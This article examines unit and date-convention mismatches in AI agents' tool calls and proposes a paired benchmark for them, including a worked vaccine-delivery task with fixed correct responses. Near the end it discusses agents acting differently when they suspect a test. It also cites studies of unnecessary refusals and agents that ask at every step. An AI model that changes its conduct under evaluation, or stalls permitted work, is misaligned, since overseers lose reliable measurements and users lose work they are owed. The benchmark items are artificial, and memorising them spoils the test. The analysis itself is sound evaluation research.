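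### Types that track units inside a program

In the 1990s the computer scientist Andrew Kennedy worked out how a programming language could check units automatically. He later helped build the idea into Microsoft's programming language F#. An F# programmer can attach a unit to a number, and the compiler, which translates the code into a runnable program, applies the rules of algebra to the units. Dividing metres by seconds gives metres per second, but adding metres to seconds causes an error that stops the program from compiling. Kennedy showed that the compiler can also infer many units, so the programmer doesn't have to label every line.

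Such types could have caught the Norwegian lottery's conversion error. In F#, the correct formula might look like this:

```fsharp
[<Measure>] type cent
[<Measure>] type euro

let toEuros (x: float<cent>) : float<euro> =
    x / 100.0<cent/euro>
```

Dividing cents by cents per euro gives euros. If the programmer multiplies instead, the compiler rejects the result because its unit is square cents per euro, not euros. The compiler wouldn't catch 1000.0 typed in place of 100.0, because the units would still match. The check also works only if the programmer gives the factor a unit.

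Unlike a checker that compares only dimensions, F# also treats pounds-force and newtons as different units.

Static checkers, such as the one Ore and colleagues built for robot software, can give existing programs some of this protection. They examine code without running it. They follow values with known units through the program, multiply and divide the units along with the numbers, and report any line where the units don't match.

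The protection ends where data leaves the program as plain numbers. Suppose both teams on Mars Climate Orbiter had used F#. The first program would have calculated the impulse in pound-force seconds and written a bare number to the file. The navigators' program would have read the number and labelled it newton-seconds, because that was the unit in the specification. Both programs would have compiled without an error, because the compiler can't check a programmer's assumption about the units in a file. F# also removes units from a program after checking them, so they aren't there when the program runs.

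Every tool call is a boundary of this kind. If an agent sends 42 to a refund program written in F#, the program labels the number as cents and consistently treats it as cents from then on, even if the agent meant dollars. Sending a unit code with the number would let the program compare the code with the unit it expects before attaching the label.

### Checks on plausibility and meaning

After the agent has chosen a value, the tool can still test whether it is believable. A refund tool might include these checks:

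```python
if amount_cents > charge.unrefunded_cents:
    reject("Refund exceeds what remains of the charge")
elif amount_cents > 20_000:
    hold_for_approval()
```

The first check compares the refund with the original payment. The second holds refunds above $200 for a person to approve, a limit that tianpan.co suggests for a shop where 99 percent of refunds are smaller. The person should see the size of the order and the refund written as "$4,200.00", because they might misread "420000" just as the agent might. Approval requests should also be rare enough to avoid alert fatigue.

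If an agent converts a $42 refund into cents twice, it sends 420000, which is $4,200. On a $5,000 order, this refund passes the first check, but the second check holds it. Neither check catches the opposite error, where the agent skips the conversion and refunds 42 cents.

To catch errors in both directions, the tool needs a second record of the value. It could ask the agent to copy the amount as the customer wrote it, such as "$42", and compare that text with the value the agent entered. This works only if the program reads the text correctly. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scoring program for Greek answers that removed commas and treated every point as a decimal point. It read 114.200, which in Greek means 114,200, as 114.2. Of six answers with a Greek thousands separator, it marked five as wrong although they were correct. It would also have read 3,5, which in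 Greek means 3.5, as 35, so it could accept a wrong answer.

For dates, the weekday can serve as a second statement of the value. 3 April 2026 is a Friday and 4 March is a Wednesday, so "Friday 03/04/2026" in an email means 3 April. The two readings fall on different weekdays for 120 of the 132 ambiguous dates in an ordinary year. The weekday must come from the email, because an agent that calculates it from a misread date will get a weekday that matches its mistake. A tool can also reject a due date that is earlier than the invoice date.

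In the dark matter project, the researchers told the model not to convert values, but it sometimes did. As a backup, the code checked whether the numbers were a plausible size for the quantity the model had named. Three papers triggered the check. The final error was a factor of about 1.3 for one paper, 1.6 for another, and 2,500 for the third, where the model had also misread the graph. The check works well here because squaring a very small number makes it far smaller, but it would rarely distinguish pounds from kilograms, which differ by a factor of only about 2.2.

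Moonwell had a check too, but it tested only whether the price was above zero.

### Valid calls that are still wrong

Stricter schemas reduce malformed calls but don't ensure that the remaining calls are right. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, gave a model the same information about its tools in three forms: prose, JSON Schema, and JSON Schema with detailed error messages. The model had to find faults in simulated software by searching logs, reading settings and running tests. The table gives the average number of unsuccessful calls.

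| Tool description | Invalid calls | Valid calls that failed to run | Valid calls that were unproductive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prose | 5.39 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| JSON Schema | 3.72 | 0.00 | 3.03 |
| JSON Schema with detailed errors | 3.72 | 0.00 | 3.03 |

The total hardly changed, at 6.86 calls with prose and 6.75 with a schema. With the schema, most of the calls that would have been invalid were valid but unproductive. The model solved no task under any condition. It had only half a billion parameters, and a stronger model might have made better use of the schema. The study also had only eight tasks, and "unproductive" meant choosing the wrong tool or repeating a search, not confusing units. Still, a developer who measured only invalid calls would have concluded that the schema made the agent better at its tasks.

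A second language model can check the meaning of an argument, which a schema can't do. Before *Gecko* simulates a tool, a helper model checks for arguments that have the right type but the wrong meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where the tool needs the stock symbol AAPL. GPT-4o detected 71 percent of these errors, GPT-4.1 nano 69 percent and Qwen2.5-7B 63 percent, and all three accepted every correct argument. *Gecko*'s fixed rules caught every formal error.

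These rates cover all errors of meaning together. The helper might do worse on units because it is instructed to accept a value when in doubt, and 4200 is a reasonable number of cents or dollars. In the appendix, its main inputs are the call and the schema. Without the customer's request for $42, it has nothing to compare the number with.

The instructions also contain their own conventions. Their examples of common-sense ranges for the helper to apply are an interest rate between 0 and 1 and a clock hour between 0 and 12. A helper that applied these ranges literally would reject an interest rate of 5 in a tool that uses percentages and an hour of 14 in a tool that uses the 24-hour clock.

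The full validator, rules and helper together, modestly raised GPT-4o's success rate with *Gecko* on a set of multi-step tasks, from 70.5 to 72.0 percent.

### Error messages that name the likely confusion

When a check rejects a value, the agent reads the error message and tries again. Anthropic recommends specific messages that suggest what to do. The site tianpan.co recommends that they state the unit, show how the tool interpreted the number, and name the suspected mix-up.

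Its own example attaches the warning to a correct value. The customer requested $42, and the message states that amount_cents=4200 "would refund $42.00", but it also includes a question about whether the agent passed dollars instead of cents. An agent that believed the message might change a correct refund into a wrong one. The warning should appear for a value of 42 instead: "amount_cents=42 would refund $0.42, but the customer requested $42.00. This field takes US cents."

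*Gecko*'s helper must explain what is wrong with an argument without suggesting the right value. This prevents it from giving the agent a wrong correction, but the agent then has to work out the correct value itself. Sigdel and Baral's detailed messages did not change the averages, though their model may have been too weak to use the messages. None of these studies tested a message about units.

### Which measure catches which mismatch

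| Kind of mismatch | Value carries its convention | Unit or meaning in the name | Types that track units | Checks on the value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | The tool can convert, if the label is right | Shows the agent what to send | Catch it inside a program | Catch large factors, or smaller ones with a second source |
| Dimension | The tool can reject mg/kg where it needs mg | "dose_mg" and "dose_mg_per_kg" look different | Catch it inside a program | Catch doses over a limit |
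| Order | Prevents later misreadings only | Can show the format to send | Don't catch it | Catch many swaps by weekday or invoice date |
| Notation | Prevents later misreadings only | Little help | Don't catch it | Catch some errors by size |
| Default category | Helps if each code has a clear definition | "is_adult" is clearer than "title" | Don't catch it | Catch some by age or by totals |

JSON allows only a point as the decimal mark and no thousands separators, so the notation of a JSON number is unambiguous. But an agent that copies 1.500 from a German order, where it means 1,500, into a JSON number orders one and a half screws. A rule that quantities must be whole numbers would block this order, but not an order for 2 screws from an agent that had misread 2.000 as two.

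Default categories need a different kind of evidence. On the flight from Birmingham, a date of birth would have shown that a passenger listed as "Miss" was an adult. The load sheet listed 65 children and the flight plan 29, and a limit on that difference could have kept the aircraft on the ground until someone explained the discrepancy.

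## How a benchmark could test for convention mismatches

Benchmarks often exclude convention mismatches on purpose, because an ambiguous date makes a task hard to grade. *UniToolCall* (2026), a test of tool calls, leaves out every tool whose schema mentions a date, time or duration. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) requires its task writers to keep time references unambiguous. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) counts an unspecified answer format as a flaw, and its examples include dates and units. These rules make sense when a benchmark tests something else, but they prevent the mistakes that a convention benchmark has to trigger.

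The design described here is a proposal. Researchers have tried out most of its parts, but separately and on other problems.

### Pairs that differ only in the tool's convention

The basic unit is a pair of tasks. In the agreeing version, a British customer asks for a delivery on 03/04, and the booking tool expects the day first. In the mismatched version, the customer, the request and the shop's records are the same, but the tool expects the month first, and its description says so. An agent may fail either task for reasons unrelated to dates, so the useful figure is the difference:

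drop = success rate when the conventions agree − success rate when they differ

The same construction works for the other kinds of mismatch.

| Kind | What the user provides | Agreeing tool | Mismatched tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | A refund of $42 | Takes dollars | Takes cents |
| Dimension | A dose of 5 mg in all | Takes mg | Takes mg per kg |
| Order | A delivery on 03/04, day first | Takes the day first | Takes the month first |
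| Notation | A German order for 1.500 screws | Reads the point as a separator | Reads the point as a decimal mark |
| Default category | An adult passenger called "Miss" | Treats "Miss" as an adult | Treats "Miss" as a child |

Two versions of a scenario can easily differ in more ways than intended. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 48 pairs of scenarios that test when agents should ask before acting. A later review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Raising the stakes made GPT-5.6 Sol act 42 percentage points less often across all the pairs about stakes, but only 12 points less often in those that passed the review.

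This benchmark could also use the checks that Zhang and colleagues applied to the single-value changes in RITE. They required each planted value to be plausible, the request and history not to reveal the change, and the right and wrong values to lead to distinguishable answers. The last check would exclude a delivery on 03/03, which is the same date whether the day or the month comes first.

### Why both locales are needed

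If every user in the benchmark were British, the drop would not reveal some faults. For example, three agents might have enough evidence to know how each user writes dates, but ignore that evidence or the tool's instructions in different ways.

| Agent's habit | British user, day-first tool | British user, month-first tool | US user, month-first tool | US user, day-first tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
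| Copies the date unchanged | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Reads every date month-first, then writes it as the tool requires | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Reads every date correctly, then writes it month-first | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |

All three agents are right half the time. The copying agent's accuracy drops by 100 points when there is a mismatch. The agent that misreads British dates has a drop of zero, because it fails British users whichever tool they have. The agent that always writes the month first also has an overall drop of zero, because the mismatch hurts it with US users and helps it with British ones.

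*Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on testing medical agents for bias, warns that a paired test can miss opposing effects that cancel in this way. The benchmark should therefore use equal numbers of users and tools from each locale and publish all four success rates as well as the drop. This balance would be easy to produce with templates, which Bhatia and colleagues used to generate their date variants.

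### Fixing the right response in advance

Each task also needs a correct response that doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, which the designers can determine by choosing what evidence to supply. If a document shows which convention the user follows, the agent should infer the convention from it. If only the user knows, the agent should ask. If nobody can answer in time and a mistake would do great harm, the agent should refuse.

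*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic check that its coding and database tasks required the agent to ask a question. A task qualified only if reference models passed it at most 5 percent of the time when they couldn't ask, and at least one model passed it close to 90 percent of the time when given all the missing information. The 5 percent limit can't apply to an ambiguous date, because a random guess between two readings is right half the time. Instead, each such task should exist in two copies that look identical to the agent, with the user meaning 3 April in one and 4 March in the other. An agent that always guesses the same way will then pass one copy and fail the other.

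The benchmark also needs clear tasks, such as a delivery on "3 April", so that an agent can't do well by asking every time. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks in which the agent should act in one and hold back in the other, and it gives credit only when the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that acts at random with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 percent. The best of the 17 models tested scored 59.5 percent.

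Benchmarks can include unclear tasks without rewarding the right response to them. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines the multi-turn part of BFCL, a well-known tool-calling leaderboard. Two of its four categories remove a needed value or tool at some point, and the documentation says the model should then ask. But the scoring program skips that turn, and the scripted user never answers questions.

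Liu and Han compared 223 of these turns with complete versions of the same turns. Their measure gave equal weight to acting when the information was present and holding back when it was missing, so a model that always acted or always asked would score 50 percent. GPT-5.4 ranked first of seven models on this measure, with 80.7 percent, but sixth on the leaderboard's own score for the same tasks. When they added a line telling GPT-5.4 not to ask, its leaderboard score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points in three categories, but its decisions did not detectably improve.

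The benchmark should also require the agent to carry out the task itself. Pochampally found that all ten models asked less often when acting with tools than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 percent of its judgements and 4.2 percent of its own attempts.

### One delivery in three versions

A clinic in Toronto writes to a medical supplier, "Please deliver the vaccines on 03/04." The supplier's agent has a booking tool with a date field described as "MM/DD/YYYY". Canadians use both date orders, so the agent can't tell from the clinic's address which date it means. The simulated date is 17 February 2025, and the supplier has free slots on both 4 March and 3 April.

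The choice of year matters because a holiday can hint at which date was meant. In 2026, 3 April is Good Friday, a public holiday in Ontario, so an agent could reasonably guess that the clinic meant 4 March. In 2025, both dates are ordinary weekdays.

The three versions differ in what the agent can find out:

- **Infer:** The clinic's file contains an earlier request for "28/01", so the clinic writes the day first.
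- **Ask:** The file contains no dates, but someone at the clinic can answer.
- **Refuse:** The file contains no dates, the clinic is closed until morning, and the tool can't cancel a booking.

The losses are invented. Vaccines that arrive on the wrong day spoil, which costs $2,000. Asking the clinic a question costs $5. Leaving the order for staff to sort out the next day costs $200. For now, assume the clinic's answers are always right.

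| Version | Expected final state | Loss if it books without asking | Loss if it asks | Loss if it refuses and reports why | Loss if it books the wrong day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infer | One delivery, on 3 April | $0 if it uses the file | $5 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Ask | One delivery, on the day the clinic meant | $1,000 on average | $5 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Refuse | No delivery, and a report giving both dates | $1,000 on average | $205, as nobody replies | $200 | $2,000 |

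A guess costs nothing in one copy of a task and $2,000 in the other, so it costs $1,000 on average. To book 3 April correctly, the agent has to send 04/03/2025. An agent that works out that the clinic means 3 April but copies "03/04" into the tool still loses $2,000.

Each version is paired with one in which the tool expects the day first. To balance the date orders, a second set uses "01/28" as the clinic's earlier request, which makes 4 March the right booking in the infer version.

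### Grading by the final state

A language model used as a judge might make the same assumption as the agent. If both read 03/04 as 4 March when the user meant 3 April, the judge will approve the wrong booking. Judges also make other mistakes. Bhatia and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority of human graders on 87 percent of 250 answers. The 13 percent disagreement is large for a benchmark that aims to detect a drop of 5 points.

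Comparing a tool call with a model answer can reject correct calls that are formatted differently. In Pochampally's test, a rule that every argument must match exactly accepted 600 of 1,011 calls to the intended tool. Two people who reviewed a sample estimated that about 95 percent of the calls did what was intended, and most of the differences were only in format. *UniToolCall* avoids this by converting dates to one format before comparing them, but a program that converts 03/04 has to assume which number is the month, just as the agent does.

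Checking what the tool stored is safer. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) ran agents on copies of office services such as Slack and Google Calendar. It recorded the database before and after each task and listed everything the agent had added, deleted or changed. The task specifies which changes should appear. Any other change counts as a failure, apart from fields the designers chose to ignore, such as automatic timestamps. For the delivery, the grader would look for exactly one new booking, stored as 2025-04-03.

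The grader needs the log of questions as well as the final state, because an agent that guessed the day correctly leaves the same booking as one that asked. The log should also record every attempt to change something, in order. In other tasks, where the tool allows cancellation, an agent might book the wrong day, notice its mistake and delete the booking. The database would then look as if the agent had done nothing, although a real van might already have left. Liu and colleagues saw a similar failure, in which agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

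A benchmark can grade refusals without a judge by requiring the agent to report problems through a tool with a field for each possible date, then checking that both dates are there. The tool should be available in every version, and its description should cover all sorts of problems, so that it doesn't give the agent a hint.

### A score that counts losses

Suppose two agents each handle 80 calendar notes, where a wrong date costs $20, and 20 vaccine deliveries, where one costs $2,000. Agent A never asks for clarification. Agent B asks about every delivery, at $5 per question, but is careless with the notes.

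| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes right | 78 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Deliveries right | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 87% |
| Loss from notes | $40 | $240 |
| Loss from deliveries | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of questions | $0 | $100 |
| Total loss | $8,040 | $2,340 |

Agent A is 7 points more accurate and loses more than three times as much.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models in a similar way on 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline to answer. A correct answer or a justified refusal earned one point. An unnecessary refusal lost two points, and a wrong answer lost an amount that depended on the question. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right response to 76.0 percent of all questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 75.5 percent, but Gemini had the higher utility score, 0.82 to Claude's 0.78.

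If questions cost $5 and mistakes cost $2,000, an agent that always asks gets almost as good a loss-weighted score as one that asks only when necessary. The benchmark should therefore also publish the pass rate on pairs of clear and unclear tasks, where an agent that always asks scores zero. Pochampally also recommends against merging such measures into one number, having found that they were only weakly related across models.

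### Simulated users who are sometimes wrong

If a language model plays the user freely, it may invent answers. This happened when an agent asked which year a user meant. Trinh and colleagues avoided this problem by storing the answers in advance. A small fixed model decides only whether the agent's question concerns one of the missing facts. If it does, the agent gets the stored answer. Otherwise, it gets the reply "irrelevant question".

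The simulated clinic needs to reply "3 April", with the month as a word, to any reasonable question about the date, because a stored "yes" isn't enough. Pochampally answered every question with "Yes, go ahead with that action." Agents went on to act in 97.5 percent of runs after simple requests for permission, but in only a third of runs after questions about timing.

Trinh and colleagues and Gulati and colleagues both simulated users who gave the true answer. Real users make mistakes, so a convention benchmark should include some wrong answers, fixed in advance and the same for every model. In half of these cases, the records could contain a clue that the answer is wrong. For example, the clinic might answer "4 March" although it is listed in its file as closed that day. A careful agent would then ask again. Where there is no clue, the agent couldn't have known the answer was wrong, so the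 failure shouldn't lower its score.

To make these exclusions, the benchmark's designers need to record who or what caused each failure. Yano and colleagues used a model to classify failures, with separate labels for errors by the agent, wrong or contradictory statements by the simulated user, and tools that accept different values from those in the instructions. If the designers planted the simulated user's wrong answers, they can apply the user label without a model.

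The right response also depends on how often the clinic answers incorrectly. If it is wrong more than about 10 percent of the time, refusing is better than asking, and the answer key for the ask version would be wrong.

### How many pairs and runs

Pairs in which the agent succeeds twice or fails twice don't show whether the mismatch made a difference. What matters is d, the share of pairs with different outcomes in the two versions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of tests for video models, gives an approximation that can be rearranged to find the number of pairs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point drop at the usual 5 percent significance level, the benchmark needs

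number of pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d ÷ 0.05²

| Pairs with different outcomes | Failed only when mismatched | Failed only when agreeing | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 0% | About 157 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% | About 314 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 7.5% | About 628 |
| 30% | 17.5% | 12.5% | About 942 |

The smallest figure assumes that the mismatch never helps and that nothing else varies. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of agents' confidence, found that the same 157 tasks would be needed to detect an improvement of 5 percent. With its 60 tasks, it would have detected such an improvement only 7.9 percent of the time.

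Agents vary from run to run, so d may well be 20 percent or more. Repeating each task averages out some of this variation. In a 198-question example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 5-point drop would take about 1,400 pairs with one run per task, 700 with three, or 450 with ten. Around 700 pairs with three runs per task looks like a reasonable target, for a total of 4,200 runs per model.

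Repeated runs also show whether an agent is consistent. Huang and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds once in three runs on every task has the same average success rate as one that succeeds every time on a third of the tasks. A company could write a rule to keep the second agent away from the tasks it fails, but it couldn't predict when the first agent would fail.

Variants of one story shouldn't count as separate evidence, because an agent that misunderstands the vaccine delivery may fail every version for the same reason. On a set of maths questions translated into several languages, Miller found that the true margin of error was 1.88 times what it would be if every translation were treated as independent. A benchmark with clustering that strong would need about 3.5 times as many items, so the 700 pairs should come from as many different stories as possible. Reporting a separate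 result for each kind of mismatch would require 700 pairs per kind, or 3,500 in all.

Writing that many by hand would be slow. Liu and colleagues generated their pairs and the simulated software automatically. Three people checked 100 pairs, and each judged between 94 and 98 percent of them well designed. For this benchmark, a program should also compute the right final state from the stated conventions, because a model that writes the answer key could misread a date like 03/04 too.

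### Whether agents would behave the same way in real work

An agent that suspects a test may behave differently from one that believes a real clinic is waiting for vaccines. It might ask more because it expects a trick, or less because it thinks nobody will be harmed. An agent would soon recognise a benchmark full of dates such as 03/04 as a test, so most of the tasks should be ordinary work with no mismatch, and the ambiguous dates should be a small part of longer jobs. The designers could also add an obvious sign of a test to some copies, such as a customer called "Test User", and check whether the agent's ask rate changes. If it changes, the other results are less trustworthy, but an unchanged rate doesn't rule out that the agent recognised both copies as tests.

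Agents may also have seen the tasks in training. Trinh and colleagues kept 100 of their 300 tasks private, and automatically generated tasks can be replaced regularly. Neither measure prevents an agent from recognising the general style of a benchmark.

Simulated offices often contain too little material unrelated to the task. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compared agents in a complete simulated company with the same agents in a smaller environment containing only material chosen for the task. The pass rate was 8.4 points higher in the smaller environment when each task counted equally. In the full company, 175 checks failed because the agent never reached the evidence, compared with 63 in the smaller environment. In the infer version of the delivery, the earlier request for "28/01" should therefore be somewhere in a file of normal size, not in the only document the agent can open.

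In five of the eight tasks in *WorkWorlds*, two experts chose different materials to include, and switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the pass rate by an average of 6.6 points. That is larger than the drop the convention benchmark aims to detect. Matched pairs help because both versions use the same materials, but the size of the drop could still depend on how easy the evidence is to find.

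### Disagreement over the right response and the losses

Designers may not agree on when an agent should ask. Pochampally had three computer science students label 156 scenarios as act, ask permission, request information or refuse. All three chose the same label for 79 scenarios, and each chose a different label for seven. Agreement with such labels can also be misleading. A simple keyword rule, written after looking at the scenarios, matched the majority label more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs.

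If designers calculate the right response from the losses and the evidence, people who disagree with it can identify which number they dispute. If doubling or halving a loss changes a task's best response, the designers should drop the task or accept both responses. The vaccine delivery task passes this test. Halving the $2,000 loss lowers the average cost of a guess from $1,000 to $500, which is still more than the $200 cost of refusing. Doubling the cost of refusing raises it to $400, which is still less than the $1,000 average cost of a guess.

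The agent also needs to know the stakes if it is expected to weigh them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends stating the penalty for errors in the instructions. It describes penalties that match real harm as impractical, because they vary with the problem, the application and the users. In the delivery task, the supplier's handbook could give the cost of spoiled vaccines, as a real handbook might. The handbook shouldn't mention date orders, because noticing the ambiguity is part of the test.

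Stating the loss may not change what an agent does. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalty for wrong answers to hard questions. Models kept answering when they should have abstained, and their scores fell below zero. A convention benchmark could test this with two copies of the same delivery, one stating a loss of $20 and the other $2,000.

The loss values will remain partly arbitrary. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), which scores agents on when to suspend an action, sets penalties of 0.05 for checking, 0.15 for asking permission and 1.00 for declining, and describes these values as experimental. To set theirs, Lei and colleagues had language models look at four questions at a time and pick the one where a mistake would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model then turned these choices into a scale. On 1,500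 questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking based on the choices of 25 people.

Since no set of losses is certain to be right, the benchmark should publish the range of losses over which its ranking holds. If a wrong delivery loses L dollars, then of the two agents compared earlier, Agent A loses 40 + 4L dollars and Agent B loses 340 + L, so B is better whenever L is above $100. Anyone who thinks spoiled vaccines cost more than that can accept the ranking without accepting the figure of $2,000. Lei and colleagues similarly varied the penalty for an unnecessary refusal, and their ranking hardly changed for penalties between 0.5 and 4 but changed substantially from 16 upwards.

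### From a drop to a real error rate

The benchmark would measure how often an agent fails when there is a mismatch, not how often mismatches happen. A company needs both figures:

extra failures per task = share of tasks with a mismatch × drop in success when there is one

If 2 percent of a supplier's orders contain a mismatch, and a mismatch lowers the agent's success rate by 30 percentage points, mismatches will spoil about 60 orders in 10,000. If 0.1 percent of orders contain one, mismatches will spoil 3 in 10,000.

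The share of tasks that contain a mismatch has to come from real records. Zhang and colleagues built their test cases from the production logs of an e-commerce platform, and a company could search its own logs for dates with two valid readings, amounts without a currency, and tools whose units differ from its customers'. People would then have to check a sample to see how many are real mismatches. The drop in performance may also differ between real and invented cases. A company could test this by running the benchmark on two copies of a few hundred tasks from its logs, with the tool's convention changed in one copy. The results would show how well findings from the invented tasks apply to that company.
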